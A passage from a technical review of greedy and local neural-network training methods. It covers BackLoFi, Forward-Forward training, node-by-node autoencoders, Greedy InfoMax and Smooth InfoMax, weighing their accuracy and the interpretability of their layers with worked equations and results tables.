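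The method also fails if a useful feature has no correlation with the label until an upper layer has learned something else. In Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, this happens in a task called the deep staircase. A much simpler version has the target

y = Q + Z·V·W,

where V, W and Z are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and Q is an unrelated quantity with an average of zero. The first layer needs to discover that the product VW matters. The average of y·VW is the average of Z, which is zero, so a search based on the label finds nothing. If an upper layer already represents Z, the search can use y·Z as its label instead. The average of y·Z·VW is then the average of Z², which is 1, and the feature becomes easy to detect.

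The second method, BackLoFi, automates this. It first builds the network greedily, then revises each layer from the top down. At each step it looks for a lower feature χ and an upper response ψ that together maximise the average of y·ψ·χ. Neither needs to predict the label by itself. In the paper's illustration, fur texture in a lower layer pairs with an upper response to an eye or ear, because the combination suggests an animal more strongly than either does alone.

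Dandi and colleagues tested the full staircase task with Gaussian inputs. Forward LoFi and layer-wise gradient descent recovered only the visible features, while BackLoFi and end-to-end gradient descent also recovered the hidden ones. According to the analysis, the visible features should need about d^2.5 examples in these settings and the hidden ones about d³, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 100,000 and 1 million examples, ignoring constants. The estimate for the hidden features depends on an additional assumption about the strength of the upper layer's signal.

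This is stronger theoretical evidence against greedy training than the polynomial example, because it shows a signal that is exactly zero for the greedy method and that no transformation of the label alone can restore. But the researchers designed the task to produce that cancellation. The analysis also covers stages that search for this kind of correlation, so it doesn't show that a stage with a deep auxiliary classifier would fail too.

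They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images, with animals and vehicles as the two classes. BackLoFi was more accurate than forward LoFi of the same width at every training set size. With a convolutional network, BackLoFi trained on 5,000 images came within 0.15 points of forward LoFi trained on 50,000. On the largest training sets, it closed about half the gap between forward LoFi and end-to-end gradient descent. The researchers chose the settings for all these methods by test error, so the absolute accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

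After a few downward passes, BackLoFi had replaced about half of the features selected by the greedy pass, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li found that small changes to the weights were enough to correct lower-layer errors. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but BackLoFi's result suggests that labels given to a greedy network's lower layers might no longer be accurate after later joint training. A lower-layer feature found through its pairing with an upper-layer response may also be hard to name from the images that activate it, because its usefulness depends on what the upper layer is detecting at the same time.

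## Forward-Forward training and inputs that keep changing

The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed in 2022, gives each layer its own objective and usually trains all the layers at once. Training them together avoids the permanent errors that come from freezing layers, but each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers below it learn (the moving-target problem). Studies of Forward-Forward have examined this problem more closely than earlier work did, and have also examined what its units respond to.

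### Positive and negative examples

Backpropagation makes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. Forward-Forward training makes two forward passes, one with good (positive) data and one with bad (negative) data, which is how it got its name according to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025). In the supervised version, a positive example combines an image with its correct label, and a negative example combines an image with a randomly chosen wrong label.

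Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive examples and weakly to negative ones. The strength of its response is called its goodness. In the simplest version, this is the sum of the squared activations:

G(h) = h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ².

The layer classifies an example as positive if its goodness is above a threshold θ. For a positive example with activations h⁺ and a negative one with activations h⁻, the local objective is

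−log σ(G(h⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(h⁻)).

Suppose a layer has four units with activations of 2, 0, 1 and 0, and θ = 4. The goodness is 4 + 1 = 5, so the layer gives the example a probability of σ(5 − 4) ≈ 0.73 of being positive. If the example is positive, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If it is negative, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31.

The slope of hᵢ² is 2hᵢ, so training changes each activation in proportion to its current value. For the positive example, the upward push on the four units is 0.27 × (4, 0, 2, 0) ≈ (1.08, 0, 0.54, 0). For a negative example, the push is downward. Because the learning signal is proportional to the image's own activations in both cases, two images with nearly the same activations give the layer nearly the same signal, apart from its size and sign.

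To classify a new image, the network tries each possible label in turn, adds up the goodness of its layers, and chooses the label with the highest total. With ten classes, this takes ten forward passes.

### Why the activations need normalising

Without normalisation, a second layer could do well without learning anything. Suppose the first layer's activations are (2, 0, 1, 0) for a positive example and (1, 0, 0.5, 0) for a negative one, giving goodness values of 5 and 1.25. A second layer that copied its input would separate the two examples as well as the first layer does.

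Dividing each list of activations by its length prevents this. Both examples become (0.89, 0, 0.45, 0), so the second layer can no longer use the first layer's goodness and must rely on differences in the pattern of activity. Normalisation can also discard a real distinction, as it does here, where the two patterns are identical. Wu and colleagues use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation before rescaling.

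In his original small experiments, Hinton reported an error of about 1.4% on MNIST, close to the 2006 results for fully connected networks trained with backpropagation. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies of 94.0% on MNIST and 60.6% on CIFAR-10 for the original method, compared with 98.8% and 87.9% for backpropagation. The two MNIST results for Forward-Forward training differ by about 4.6 percentage points, so the set-up evidently matters a great deal.

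### How layers disturb one another

Wu and colleagues analyse residual networks in which each of L layers adds a small correction to its input. If the input is h, the output is

h + (1/L)·φ(LN(Wh)),

where LN is layer normalisation and φ is a function such as max(0, x).

They begin with a single layer and keep the others frozen. Let E be the layer's loss and E* the lowest loss it can reach near its starting weights. They prove that, under certain conditions,

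(size of the gradient)² ≥ 2μ(E − E*),

where μ is a positive constant. The gradient therefore cannot vanish while the layer still has room to improve, and gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess loss at every step.

When all the layers train at once, each step has two effects on a layer's loss. The layer's own update lowers it, while updates to the layers below change its input and may raise it. Let Vₖ be the excess loss after k steps, averaged over the layers. The theorem says that

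Vₖ ≤ (1 − ημ/2)ᵏ V₀ + C·e^(2ρ)·β/μ².

Here η is the step size, β measures how sharply the loss curves, ρ measures how strongly a layer's correction responds to changes in its input, and C is a constant. The first term shrinks towards zero, leaving the second as the error floor. The factor e^(2ρ) appears because each layer can amplify a change from the layers below by up to 1 + ρ/L, and L such factors multiply to at most e^ρ.

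For example, suppose each step removes 1% of the excess loss, but changes in the layers below add 0.002. Starting from 1, the excess falls to 0.49 after 100 steps and 0.205 after 500. It never falls below 0.2, where the two effects balance. Taking smaller steps does not lower the bound, because it reduces both effects by the same proportion.

This is an upper bound, so the actual loss may fall below it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the loss must have a floor. Their evidence for a floor comes from networks of 2 to 16 layers that learned to separate two clusters of random points. The loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then slowed near a level that depended on depth.

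However, the step size in this experiment also shrank over time, as 5/(50 + t) at step t. The steps in the remaining 199,000 updates add up to only about 1.7 times those in the first 1,000, so some slowing would be expected even if each layer's input were fixed. In theory, the upper layers could also still recover. The first layer's input is the data, which never change, so under the paper's assumptions that layer should eventually settle. The second layer's input then settles too, and so on upwards. Belilovsky and colleagues' earlier proof of convergence relies on lower stages settling quickly enough. The plateau may therefore be very slow progress instead of a permanent limit, though this makes little practical difference if training ends before the upper layers recover.

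### How representations become more alike

Wu and colleagues also describe layer collapse, a problem that does not depend on when each layer trains. For every pair of images, they measure the similarity of a layer's normalised outputs, which is 1 if the two outputs are identical. If the similarity is 1 for every pair, the layer has collapsed and no classifier can use its output to tell the images apart.

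Let Σ be the table of similarities at layer ℓ, Σ₀ the same table for the input, and J a table filled with 1s. The collapse theorem says that

‖Σ − J‖ ≤ C·e^(−|λ|ℓ/2)·‖Σ₀ − J‖,

where λ is the average exponential rate at which small differences grow or shrink from layer to layer. The result applies when λ is negative and the outputs are already fairly similar. If two images start with a similarity of 0.2 and each layer removes a fifth of the remaining difference, their similarity is 0.74 after five layers and 0.91 after ten.

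The researchers summarise such tables by their effective rank, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is roughly the number of independent directions the outputs use. For the two images in the example, the effective rank falls from 1.92 at the start to 1.09 after ten layers.

Collapse also weakens learning. In Forward-Forward training, each image's learning signal lies along its own activations, so when the activations become alike, the signals do too, and the layer can learn little except how to move along one shared direction. Backpropagation's signal also depends on the error at the output. If images of a cat and a truck produce nearly the same activations, their different labels still produce different errors, which can push the activations apart. The researchers subtract 1 from the effective rank of each layer's learning signals and add up the results. Under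 their assumptions, this total grows in proportion to depth with backpropagation but stays below a fixed limit with Forward-Forward training.

These assumptions are strong. The collapse theorem treats the layers' weights as independent random draws from one distribution, which describes an untrained network better than a trained one. The theorem does not involve Forward-Forward training, so the case against the algorithm depends on a further argument that its objective cannot counteract the collapse. The result for backpropagation assumes that errors travel down through the network in nearly the same way for every image. In tests with random inputs and untrained networks, this assumption became more accurate with depth.

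The convergence guarantees also apply only while the weights stay near their starting values, which is most plausible in very wide networks. Wu and colleagues do not establish that the weights stay there through long training in which the features change substantially. They also say their two mechanisms may not fully explain Forward-Forward training's weakness.

### Experiments on the gap with backpropagation

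The most informative experiment used one 12-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10. The researchers divided the network into blocks and gave each block its own goodness objective. Gradients could pass between layers within a block but not between blocks. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Layers in each block | Best accuracy | Effective rank of learning signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
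| 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| 12, ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Letting gradients pass through more layers raised accuracy by almost 26 points. The diversity of the learning signals can explain only part of this gain, because accuracy rose by 14 points between two-layer and four-layer blocks while the effective rank stayed at about 5. Larger blocks also mean fewer objectives and fewer places where one block can disturb the next, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Even when gradients passed through all 12 layers, the goodness objective did worse than ordinary backpropagation on a classification objective.

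Another test directly altered the weight updates in a three-layer network, spreading each one evenly over many directions without changing its overall size. Forward-Forward accuracy rose from 47.4% to 57.7%, which is good evidence that updates confined to a few directions hold the method back. But backpropagation with the same change reached 79.0%, so most of the gap between the two methods remained.

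A broader comparison helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of training locally. All the methods in this table were trained for the same number of passes through CIFAR-10, but each kept its own normalisation and its own way of reading out the answer.

| Training | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 47.98% | 52.31% | 54.05% |
| Local classifiers, Belilovsky and colleagues | 78.45% | 77.95% | 77.69% |
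| Local objectives, Nøkland and Eidnes | 82.82% | 82.51% | 82.75% |
| Backpropagation | 79.26% | 85.30% | 86.12% |

Local training with better objectives came close to backpropagation, and Nøkland and Eidnes's method beat it in the three-layer network. Most of the Forward-Forward deficit here therefore comes from its objective. Training on goodness teaches each layer only to detect whether an image and a label match, while a local classifier has to distinguish all ten classes. The gap between Forward-Forward training and backpropagation also barely changed with depth, staying between 31 and 33 points.

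The gap depends heavily on the training set-up, so a single accuracy figure for Forward-Forward is hard to interpret without it. In a separate test on a three-layer network with the same numbers of channels, Wu and colleagues report 73.73% for Forward-Forward training and 76.03% for backpropagation, a difference of 2.3 points. That test used 50 passes through the data instead of 200, a changing threshold and limits on the size of the gradients.

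The gap was larger on harder tasks. In residual networks of 18 to 56 layers on CIFAR-10, goodness-based methods scored between 31% and 42%, while backpropagation scored about 95%. The researchers also trained language models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model's next-word prediction is spread across (lower is better). With backpropagation, perplexity fell from 138 in a two-layer model to 28 in a 12-layer model that had more training text. With Forward-Forward training, it fell from 516 to 258, with no improvement between 8 and 12 layers.

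### What freezing the layers would change

Training the layers in sequence would remove the problem of changing inputs. Wu and colleagues' single-layer result would then apply to each layer, and the error-floor term would disappear.

Sequential training might not prevent collapse. If a frozen layer gives almost the same output for a cat and a truck, the next layer can enlarge the small difference that remains. But its goodness objective does little to encourage this unless the difference helps separate correct from incorrect labels.

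It is therefore unclear whether sequential Forward-Forward training would be more accurate than simultaneous training. With supervised stages, Wang and colleagues got better results from training all stages simultaneously than from freezing each one, so in that setting changing inputs did no more harm than freezing. A direct test would train the same Forward-Forward network both ways and compare each layer's final loss and the similarity of its outputs.

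Other evidence suggests that later Forward-Forward layers can lose useful information. *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that, depending on the task, an earlier layer can be better for classification than a later one. In networks trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, backpropagation produced two separate clusters, while Forward-Forward separated most of the images but left a region where the digits mixed. Later layers could also be worse for classification in networks that used backpropagation with a goodness loss, which again suggests that the objective is responsible.

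### Groups of units for each category

A layer that is poor for classification may still have interpretable units. Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* that images of the same category tend to activate the same small group of units. They compare these groups to the sparse activity seen in the cortex during perception.

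Networks trained in the standard way with backpropagation did not show this sparsity, but it did appear when the researchers used backpropagation to optimise the Forward-Forward objective. Sparse activity therefore doesn't require training without a backward pass, and the objective seems to matter more than whether each layer learns separately.

Squaring the activations gives one reason to expect sparsity. Two units with activations of 1 contribute 2 to the goodness, while one unit with an activation of 2 contributes 4, so the same total activity counts for more when fewer units share it. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) followed a single layer of 2,000 units as it trained on MNIST. After most updates, activity had become sparser for more than half of the images in the batch. This was true of both positive and negative examples, even though the objective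 rewards strong responses to positive ones.

Category-specific groups are evidence that each group as a whole is selective, but they do not show that each unit detects a feature a person could name. If the label is part of the input, a group that responds to sevens may also be responding partly to the label "7". This could be a particular concern with the method in *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), which spreads the label over the whole image so that it is present at every position. The paper used heatmaps of the image regions that contributed evidence for a class and concluded that the learned features were meaningful. A stricter check would change the label while keeping the image fixed, and see which units respond.

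Tang and colleagues assigned groups of units to categories before training. They trained three Forward-Forward layers on the output of CLIP, a model that had already learned to match images with text. Positive examples combined two images from the same broad category, and negative examples combined images from different categories. In the examples they show, a first-layer unit responds to eggnog, a second-layer unit to things that fasten or link, such as padlocks and chains, and a third-layer unit to water in the background.

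If this pattern held for most units, it would be direct evidence that upper layers can be readable under local training, but the quantitative evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. For each unit, a language model captioned the 20 images that activated it most and proposed a concept they shared. Two language models then judged whether each caption contained the concept, and they found it in about 83% of cases. The test covered only 430 units, selected because their top images resembled one another. It also used the same 20 images to propose and check each concept, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions predict responses to new images. The evidence that abstraction increases with depth consists of examples, and some of the meaning may come from CLIP's output, which is already well organised.

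### Selective units in a collapsed layer

A layer can have category-specific units and still lose the distinctions within each category. Suppose a layer has a separate group of units for each of ten digits and is tested on 100 images of each. Every image of a digit activates that digit's group in the same way and activates no other group. Each unit is perfectly selective, but the layer has lost all the differences between one 7 and another, such as slant or a crossbar. The effective rank of its outputs for the 1,000 images is only 10.

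The effective rank can be much lower without affecting the groups. Suppose every image also activates a set of shared units, which account for 90% of the squared activity. Two images of the same digit still have a similarity of 1, but images of different digits now have a similarity of 0.9. The effective rank falls to about 1.2, which looks like near-total collapse, but each digit still has its own group and a linear probe can identify all ten. Shared activity lowers Wu and colleagues' measure because it is calculated without subtracting the average activity.

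If a layer collapsed completely, every image would produce the same activations, so sparse groups that overlap little are a sign that it has not. A low effective rank alone does not show that a layer's units are uninterpretable. The lost information matters more for the layers above. In the ten-digit example, a person could name every unit correctly, but a later layer would receive no information about an image except which digit it shows. The later layer's units might be just as easy to label, but they could not represent slant, stroke thickness or any other detail that the layer below had discarded.

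## Stages trained to be easier to read

In most experiments so far, any readable units were a by-product of training for some other purpose. A few researchers have changed the greedy procedure to make its stages easier to read. One method trains a layer's units one by one, so that a unit is less likely to mix several features. Another trains them together but adds a penalty on the form of the layer's output. Its designers measured how concentrated the information was at three depths.

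### Training one unit at a time

When all the units in a layer train together, one unit can pick up a mixture of two features as long as other units cancel the part that doesn't belong. The layer as a whole still works, but the unit is hard to interpret by itself. Wu and Magdon-Ismail (2016), in *Node-By-Node Greedy Deep Learning for Interpretable Features*, blame this for the puzzling first-layer pictures that ordinary greedy pretraining produced on handwritten digits. They propose training each layer's units one at a time, freezing each unit before training the next.

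Each layer is still an autoencoder, but each unit learns from its own share of the data. In the unsupervised version, the first unit learns a feature common to all the images, and the algorithm tries to reconstruct every image from that feature alone. It then ranks the images by reconstruction error and splits the ranking into equal groups, one for each remaining unit. The supervised version gives each class the same number of units and divides the class's images among its units. Wu and Magdon-Ismail trained a network with 200 first-layer units on 7,291 images of digits, so each unit had about 37 images.

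Ranking by error is a rough way to find images that belong together. A 1 and an 8 may end up in the same group because they are equally hard to rebuild, though for different reasons. Wu and Magdon-Ismail call the error an approximate proxy and leave better ways of dividing the data to later work.

Units that train separately may learn nearly the same feature. To prevent this, the algorithm stores the total that the earlier units contribute to each reconstruction, and the new unit trains on

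reconstruction = A × (total from earlier units) + (contribution of the new unit).

The number A is called the amnesia factor. If a pixel's true value is 1 and the earlier units supply 0.6, the new unit's target is 0.4 with A = 1, 0.7 with A = 0.5, and the full 1 with A = 0, as if no other unit existed. Test accuracy on the digits was highest with A = 0.4, at 93.4%, compared with 92.3% with A = 1 and 91.5% with A = 0.

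Pretraining was faster because most images train only one unit per layer. It took 604 seconds instead of 4,042 without labels, and 339 instead of 1,293 with labels. After fine-tuning, the network pretrained without labels scored 93.1%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary greedy pretraining. The gap was larger with labels, at 92.3% compared with 93.9%.

The evidence for readability is a set of pictures in which Wu and Magdon-Ismail compare, for each version, the weights of nine units with those of nine from ordinary pretraining. Judging by eye, they found recognisable digits in their own units but mostly not in the ordinary ones. They note that principal components analysis, a much older linear method, gives comparable pictures.

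Digit-shaped pictures are also unsurprising in the supervised version, where each unit is trained on only about 37 images, all of the same digit. They don't show that the unit responds only to that digit. A unit trained only on 7s is never trained not to respond to a 1 or a 9, so its picture could look like a 7 even if the unit fails the selectivity test.

The main paper includes weight pictures only for the first hidden layer, not for the second, which has 150 units. For a simpler set of digits, the researchers also plotted the outputs of some hidden units against one another. The digit classes separated about as well as with ordinary pretraining, but this is a result about classification, not readability. The paper therefore gives some reason to think that training units separately makes a first layer more readable, but no evidence about the layers above it.

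### Greedy InfoMax and the InfoNCE loss

Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) introduced Greedy InfoMax in *Putting An End to End-to-End*. They call its stages gradient-isolated modules because no gradient passes between them. A later method designed for readability uses Greedy InfoMax's local objective, although Greedy InfoMax itself was not designed for that purpose.

The method relies on neighbouring pieces of data having a lot in common. Two nearby fragments of a recording usually share a speaker and often a speech sound, and two nearby patches of a photograph may show the same object. Each stage therefore learns to distinguish the fragment that really follows the current one from fragments chosen at random from other recordings, which have much less in common with it.

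Let zₜ be a stage's output for fragment t, and let zⱼ be its output for some candidate fragment. The stage scores how likely the candidate is to come k steps later:

fₖ(zⱼ, zₜ) = exp(zⱼᵀWₖzₜ),

where Wₖ is a table of weights that the stage learns for that step and discards after training. The local objective, known as InfoNCE, is the average over the training data of

−Σₖ log [fₖ(zₜ₊ₖ, zₜ) / Σⱼ fₖ(zⱼ, zₜ)].

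The sum over j includes the true fragment and a set of randomly chosen ones. Suppose there are three random fragments, and zⱼᵀWₖzₜ is 2 for the true one and 0 for each of the others. The scores are then 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, so the stage gives the true fragment a probability of 7.39/10.39 ≈ 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the stage scored all four fragments equally, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss log 4 ≈ 1.39.

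The loss also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between zₜ and zₜ₊ₖ. With N candidates, the bound is log N minus the average loss for step k. If the average loss were 0.34 in the example, the two outputs would share at least 1.39 − 0.34 = 1.05 nats of information, or about 1.5 bits. The bound cannot exceed log N, which is about 3.5 bits for one true candidate and ten random ones, though the outputs may share more than that.

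Löwe and colleagues argue that this objective suits greedy training because it also raises a bound on the information that a stage's output shares with its own future input. A stage trained to predict labels can keep only what helps with that task, but an InfoNCE stage has to keep whatever helps identify what comes next, which is likely to include much of what later stages need. It can still discard details that last only a moment, because they are little help in identifying the next fragment.

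### Results on images and speech

For images, the researchers used STL-10, a collection of mostly unlabelled photographs in ten classes. They cut each 64-by-64-pixel crop into overlapping patches and trained a 50-layer residual network, divided into three stages, to recognise which patches lie further down the image. For speech, they used 100 hours of LibriSpeech, which contains recordings of people reading aloud. That network had five convolutional layers and a recurrent layer, which combines information over time. A linear classifier on the finished network then identified the object in the image, or the speaker or phone (individual speech sound) in the recording.

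| Training | Objects | Speakers | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy InfoMax | 81.9% | 99.4% | 62.5% |
| Similar objective, end-to-end | 80.5% | 99.6% | 64.9% |
| Supervised stages | 65.2% | 98.7% | 73.4% |
| Supervised, end-to-end | 71.4% | 98.9% | 77.7% |
| Random weights | 27.0% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Without labels, greedy training did about as well as end-to-end training. It was slightly ahead on the photographs, but the gap was smaller than the variation between end-to-end runs, which was about 3 points. With labels, greedy training did worse than end-to-end training, by about 6 points on the photographs and 4 on the phones. This fits the argument that InfoNCE stages keep more of the information that later stages need.

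Both unlabelled methods did well on speakers but poorly on phones, which shows the objective's weakness. A speaker's identity lasts through the whole recording, whereas a phone lasts only a fraction of a second. Much of the phone accuracy also depended on the recurrent layer. Without that layer, phone accuracy fell to 50.8%, while speaker accuracy barely changed.

Löwe and colleagues usually trained all the stages together. When they instead trained the image network one stage at a time and froze each stage, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.8%, and the upper stages overfitted more. They tentatively suggest that the noisy output of a partly trained lower stage acts as a regulariser for the stages above. Wang and colleagues later offered a similar explanation for supervised stages.

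To show what the stages had learned, the researchers displayed groups of four image patches that strongly activated a chosen unit, at three depths. They describe the units as appearing to extract increasingly semantic features. This follows the recognition test but omits its check on new images, and the paper doesn't report how typical the displayed units are. The evidence that accuracy improves with depth is firmer, since a linear probe made fewer errors in identifying speakers after each successive layer.

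### Smooth InfoMax

Speech networks trained without labels tend to mix pitch, loudness, syntax and meaning across many units. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues point this out in *Posthoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Self-Supervised Speech Encoders* and try to separate the features after training. In *Smooth InfoMax*, Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2025) instead change the training so that each stage produces a more orderly output.

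They borrow the change from the variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that turns each input into a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single code. A Smooth InfoMax stage computes two numbers for each dimension of its output, a mean μ and a spread σ, and then draws the output at random:

z = μ + σε,

where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each stage minimises

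InfoNCE + β·½ Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stage's cloud is from a standard normal distribution in every dimension. The number β sets its weight. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the penalty, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds 2.32β.

A dimension that always has μ = 0 and σ = 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. To carry information, a dimension has to shift its mean or narrow its spread for some inputs, which increases the penalty. A dimension that does little to identify the next fragment should therefore drift towards noise, leaving fewer dimensions for a person to examine. The penalty applies to the output of every convolutional stage, not only the top one.

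Denoodt and colleagues state two conjectures about the space of possible outputs, which they support with arguments but don't prove.

1. The outputs cover the area around the origin without gaps. Each input occupies a region instead of a single point, and the penalty draws all the regions towards the origin, so they are likely to fill the space between them.
2. The space is smooth with respect to the information that neighbouring fragments share. If two outputs z and z′ are close, then fₖ(zₜ₊ₖ, z) ≈ fₖ(zₜ₊ₖ, z′).

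We learn little from the formula in the second conjecture alone, because fₖ has no jumps in Greedy InfoMax either. The noise makes the formula more informative, because the stage draws a random point from the cloud every time and so does well only if most points in the cloud give similar scores. The stage can't avoid this requirement by shrinking the cloud to a point, because the penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

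If both conjectures hold, a person can find out what a dimension does by changing it slightly and converting the result back into sound with a decoder trained to rebuild recordings from the frozen stage's output. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Smooth InfoMax*, Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024) argue that a decoder should work better than activation maximisation because it has learned to produce sounds like those in its training set. However, a decoder can also add plausible details that the stage never represented, as the later version acknowledges.

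To check smoothness, they encoded two made-up words, "bidi" and "baga", and decoded points along the line between the two outputs of the third stage. The sound changed gradually and never turned into nonsense. The published example uses only Smooth InfoMax, so it doesn't show how much worse Greedy InfoMax would have done.

### What the penalty costs

The researchers compared the two methods on LibriSpeech and on 851 artificial recordings of simple syllables, such as "gi-ga-bu". Both networks had three convolutional stages, each with 512 output dimensions, followed by a recurrent layer without the penalty. The penalty's weight β was 0.01 for the artificial speech and 0.001 for LibriSpeech.

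| Task | Greedy InfoMax | Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers, LibriSpeech | 98.60% | 96.02% |
| Phones, LibriSpeech | 61.80% | 60.22% |
| Vowels, artificial speech | 95.24% | 92.58% |
| Syllables, artificial speech | 50.0% | 44.53% |

Smooth InfoMax is between 1.6 and 5.5 points less accurate than Greedy InfoMax. The gap is largest for syllables, where β was ten times higher than on LibriSpeech and Greedy InfoMax was already weak. A supervised network reached 83.32% on the same syllables, so both methods had lost much of the information that distinguishes consonants. The decoded sounds support this, since their vowels were correct but their consonants were often unclear or wrong. Someone using the decoder to explain a Smooth InfoMax network would therefore learn little about consonants, because the network had kept little information about them.

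The penalty lowered scores on the speaker probes by about 20 percentage points after the first stage but only about 4 after the third. Greedy InfoMax scored 88.29%, 97.83% and 98.56% after the first, second and third stages, while Smooth InfoMax scored 68.36%, 91.76% and 94.32%.

The second stage receives only the first stage's output, yet it scored 23 points higher on the speaker probe. The first stage must therefore have passed on most of the missing speaker information, in a form that a linear probe on its time-averaged output couldn't use. The later stages also learned well from inputs that contained deliberate random noise. An early layer can thus be noisy and score poorly on a probe without ruining the layers above it, provided the information is still there.

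### How many dimensions change a sound

Denoodt and colleagues then tested concentration directly, in five steps.

1. Train a decoder D on the outputs of one frozen stage.
2. Take the stage's outputs for two recordings, a start and a target.
3. Find the N dimensions, out of 512, in which the two outputs differ most on average over time.
4. Replace those dimensions of the start with the target's values and leave the rest alone.
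5. Decode the altered output and measure how far it still is from the decoded target.

They report the remaining distance as a relative error, which is 100% if the change had no effect and 0% if it produced the target exactly. For example, if the decoded start and target are 0.2 apart and the altered sound is 0.05 from the target, the relative error on this scale is 25%. The formula printed in the paper divides by the distance between the start and the altered sound, which would be zero if the change had no effect. Dividing instead by the distance between the start and the target fits the scale the researchers describe, and probably the numbers in their table.

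These are the relative errors on LibriSpeech:

| Stage | Method | 8 changed | 32 changed | 128 changed | 256 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greedy InfoMax | 87.47% | 71.65% | 39.52% | 16.8% |
| 1 | Smooth InfoMax | 64.92% | 15.55% | 6.96% | 3.53% |
| 2 | Greedy InfoMax | 90.82% | 76.6% | 54.25% | 31.32% |
| 2 | Smooth InfoMax | 74.74% | 49.4% | 22.44% | 12.39% |
| 3 | Greedy InfoMax | 85.08% | 71.47% | 57.0% | 35.95% |
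| 3 | Smooth InfoMax | 75.54% | 64.75% | 39.23% | 23.38% |

Smooth InfoMax has the lower error in every comparison. In its first stage, changing 32 of the 512 dimensions moves the decoded sound most of the way to the target. Greedy InfoMax needs changes to about half of all its dimensions for a similar result.

With 32 dimensions changed, however, Smooth InfoMax's advantage shrinks with depth, from 56 points in the first stage to 27 in the second and 7 in the third. The paper does not draw this conclusion from its table, and stresses that Smooth InfoMax needs fewer dimensions at every depth. With 256 dimensions changed, the lead no longer shrinks steadily. It is 13, 19 and 13 points across the three stages, partly because both methods' errors are approaching zero.

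Another way to read the results is by how many dimensions it takes to bring the error below 40%. These counts are rough because the researchers tested only powers of two from 2 to 512.

| Stage | LibriSpeech, Greedy | LibriSpeech, Smooth | Artificial speech, Greedy | Artificial speech, Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 128 | 256 | 32 |

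On LibriSpeech, Smooth InfoMax needs 1/8 as many dimensions as Greedy InfoMax in the first stage, 1/4 as many in the second and 1/2 as many in the third. The advantage is larger on the artificial speech but also shrinks, from 1/32 as many dimensions to 1/8. The artificial recordings are much simpler and β was also higher for them, so it isn't clear which difference helped the third stage more.

The experiments don't explain the decline. A third-stage output summarises a longer stretch of sound than a first-stage output, so it may need more dimensions. Differences between the decoders may also contribute. Each stage has its own decoder, which mirrors the layers it has to undo, and the first stage's decoder has two extra layers to improve its reconstructions. Comparisons between the two methods at the same depth are therefore safer than comparisons between depths. But worse decoders at the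 upper stages should have affected Greedy InfoMax too, and when 32 dimensions were changed, its error was almost the same in the first and third stages.

The test is also easier to pass than it seems. It compares one decoded sound with another, not with the original recording, so a decoder that always blurred the consonants could still score 0%. The procedure also chooses a new set of dimensions for each pair of recordings. A result of 15.55% with 32 dimensions therefore means that the difference between two particular sounds is mostly in those 32 dimensions. The next pair may differ in another 32, so a person who wants to follow the whole stage may have to track many more.

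A different measurement partly addresses this. Linear probes for vowels and speakers, fitted once for all the recordings, had more weights near zero with Smooth InfoMax than with Greedy InfoMax. Smooth InfoMax therefore seems to concentrate information about those properties in a smaller, fixed set of dimensions. However, the researchers compared only the weight distributions and didn't fit new probes to just the most important dimensions to see how much accuracy remained.

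All the Smooth InfoMax stages trained in parallel, so the moving-target problem applied to the upper ones. It is an open question whether freezing each stage in turn would leave the upper stages more concentrated or less. Denoodt and colleagues note that the penalty can also be added to networks trained end to end, and they give a small example with images. The comparison with Greedy InfoMax suggests that the combination of noise and penalty helped, but it can't show that local training did, because both networks were trained locally.

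Even when a stage concentrates information in a few dimensions, those dimensions may be hard to name. Suppose a stage stores a vowel's height v and a speaker's pitch p in two dimensions, as v + p and v − p. The two dimensions hold all the information about both properties, which is as concentrated as possible, but neither corresponds to vowel height or pitch alone. Theory for variational autoencoders suggests that the penalty discourages such mixtures, and Denoodt and colleagues rely on earlier tests of that theory instead of repeating them. They published decoded sounds but didn't test whether listeners could say what any single dimension controls.

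## Sparse dictionaries trained on a language model's frozen layers

Researchers can also add an interpretable stage to a network that is already trained. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels from the outputs of one frozen layer of a language model. This resembles a single step of greedy training, except that the language model itself was trained end to end and only the added stages are trained separately. Researchers add these stages to find out what the model's layers represent, and the model doesn't need them to make predictions.

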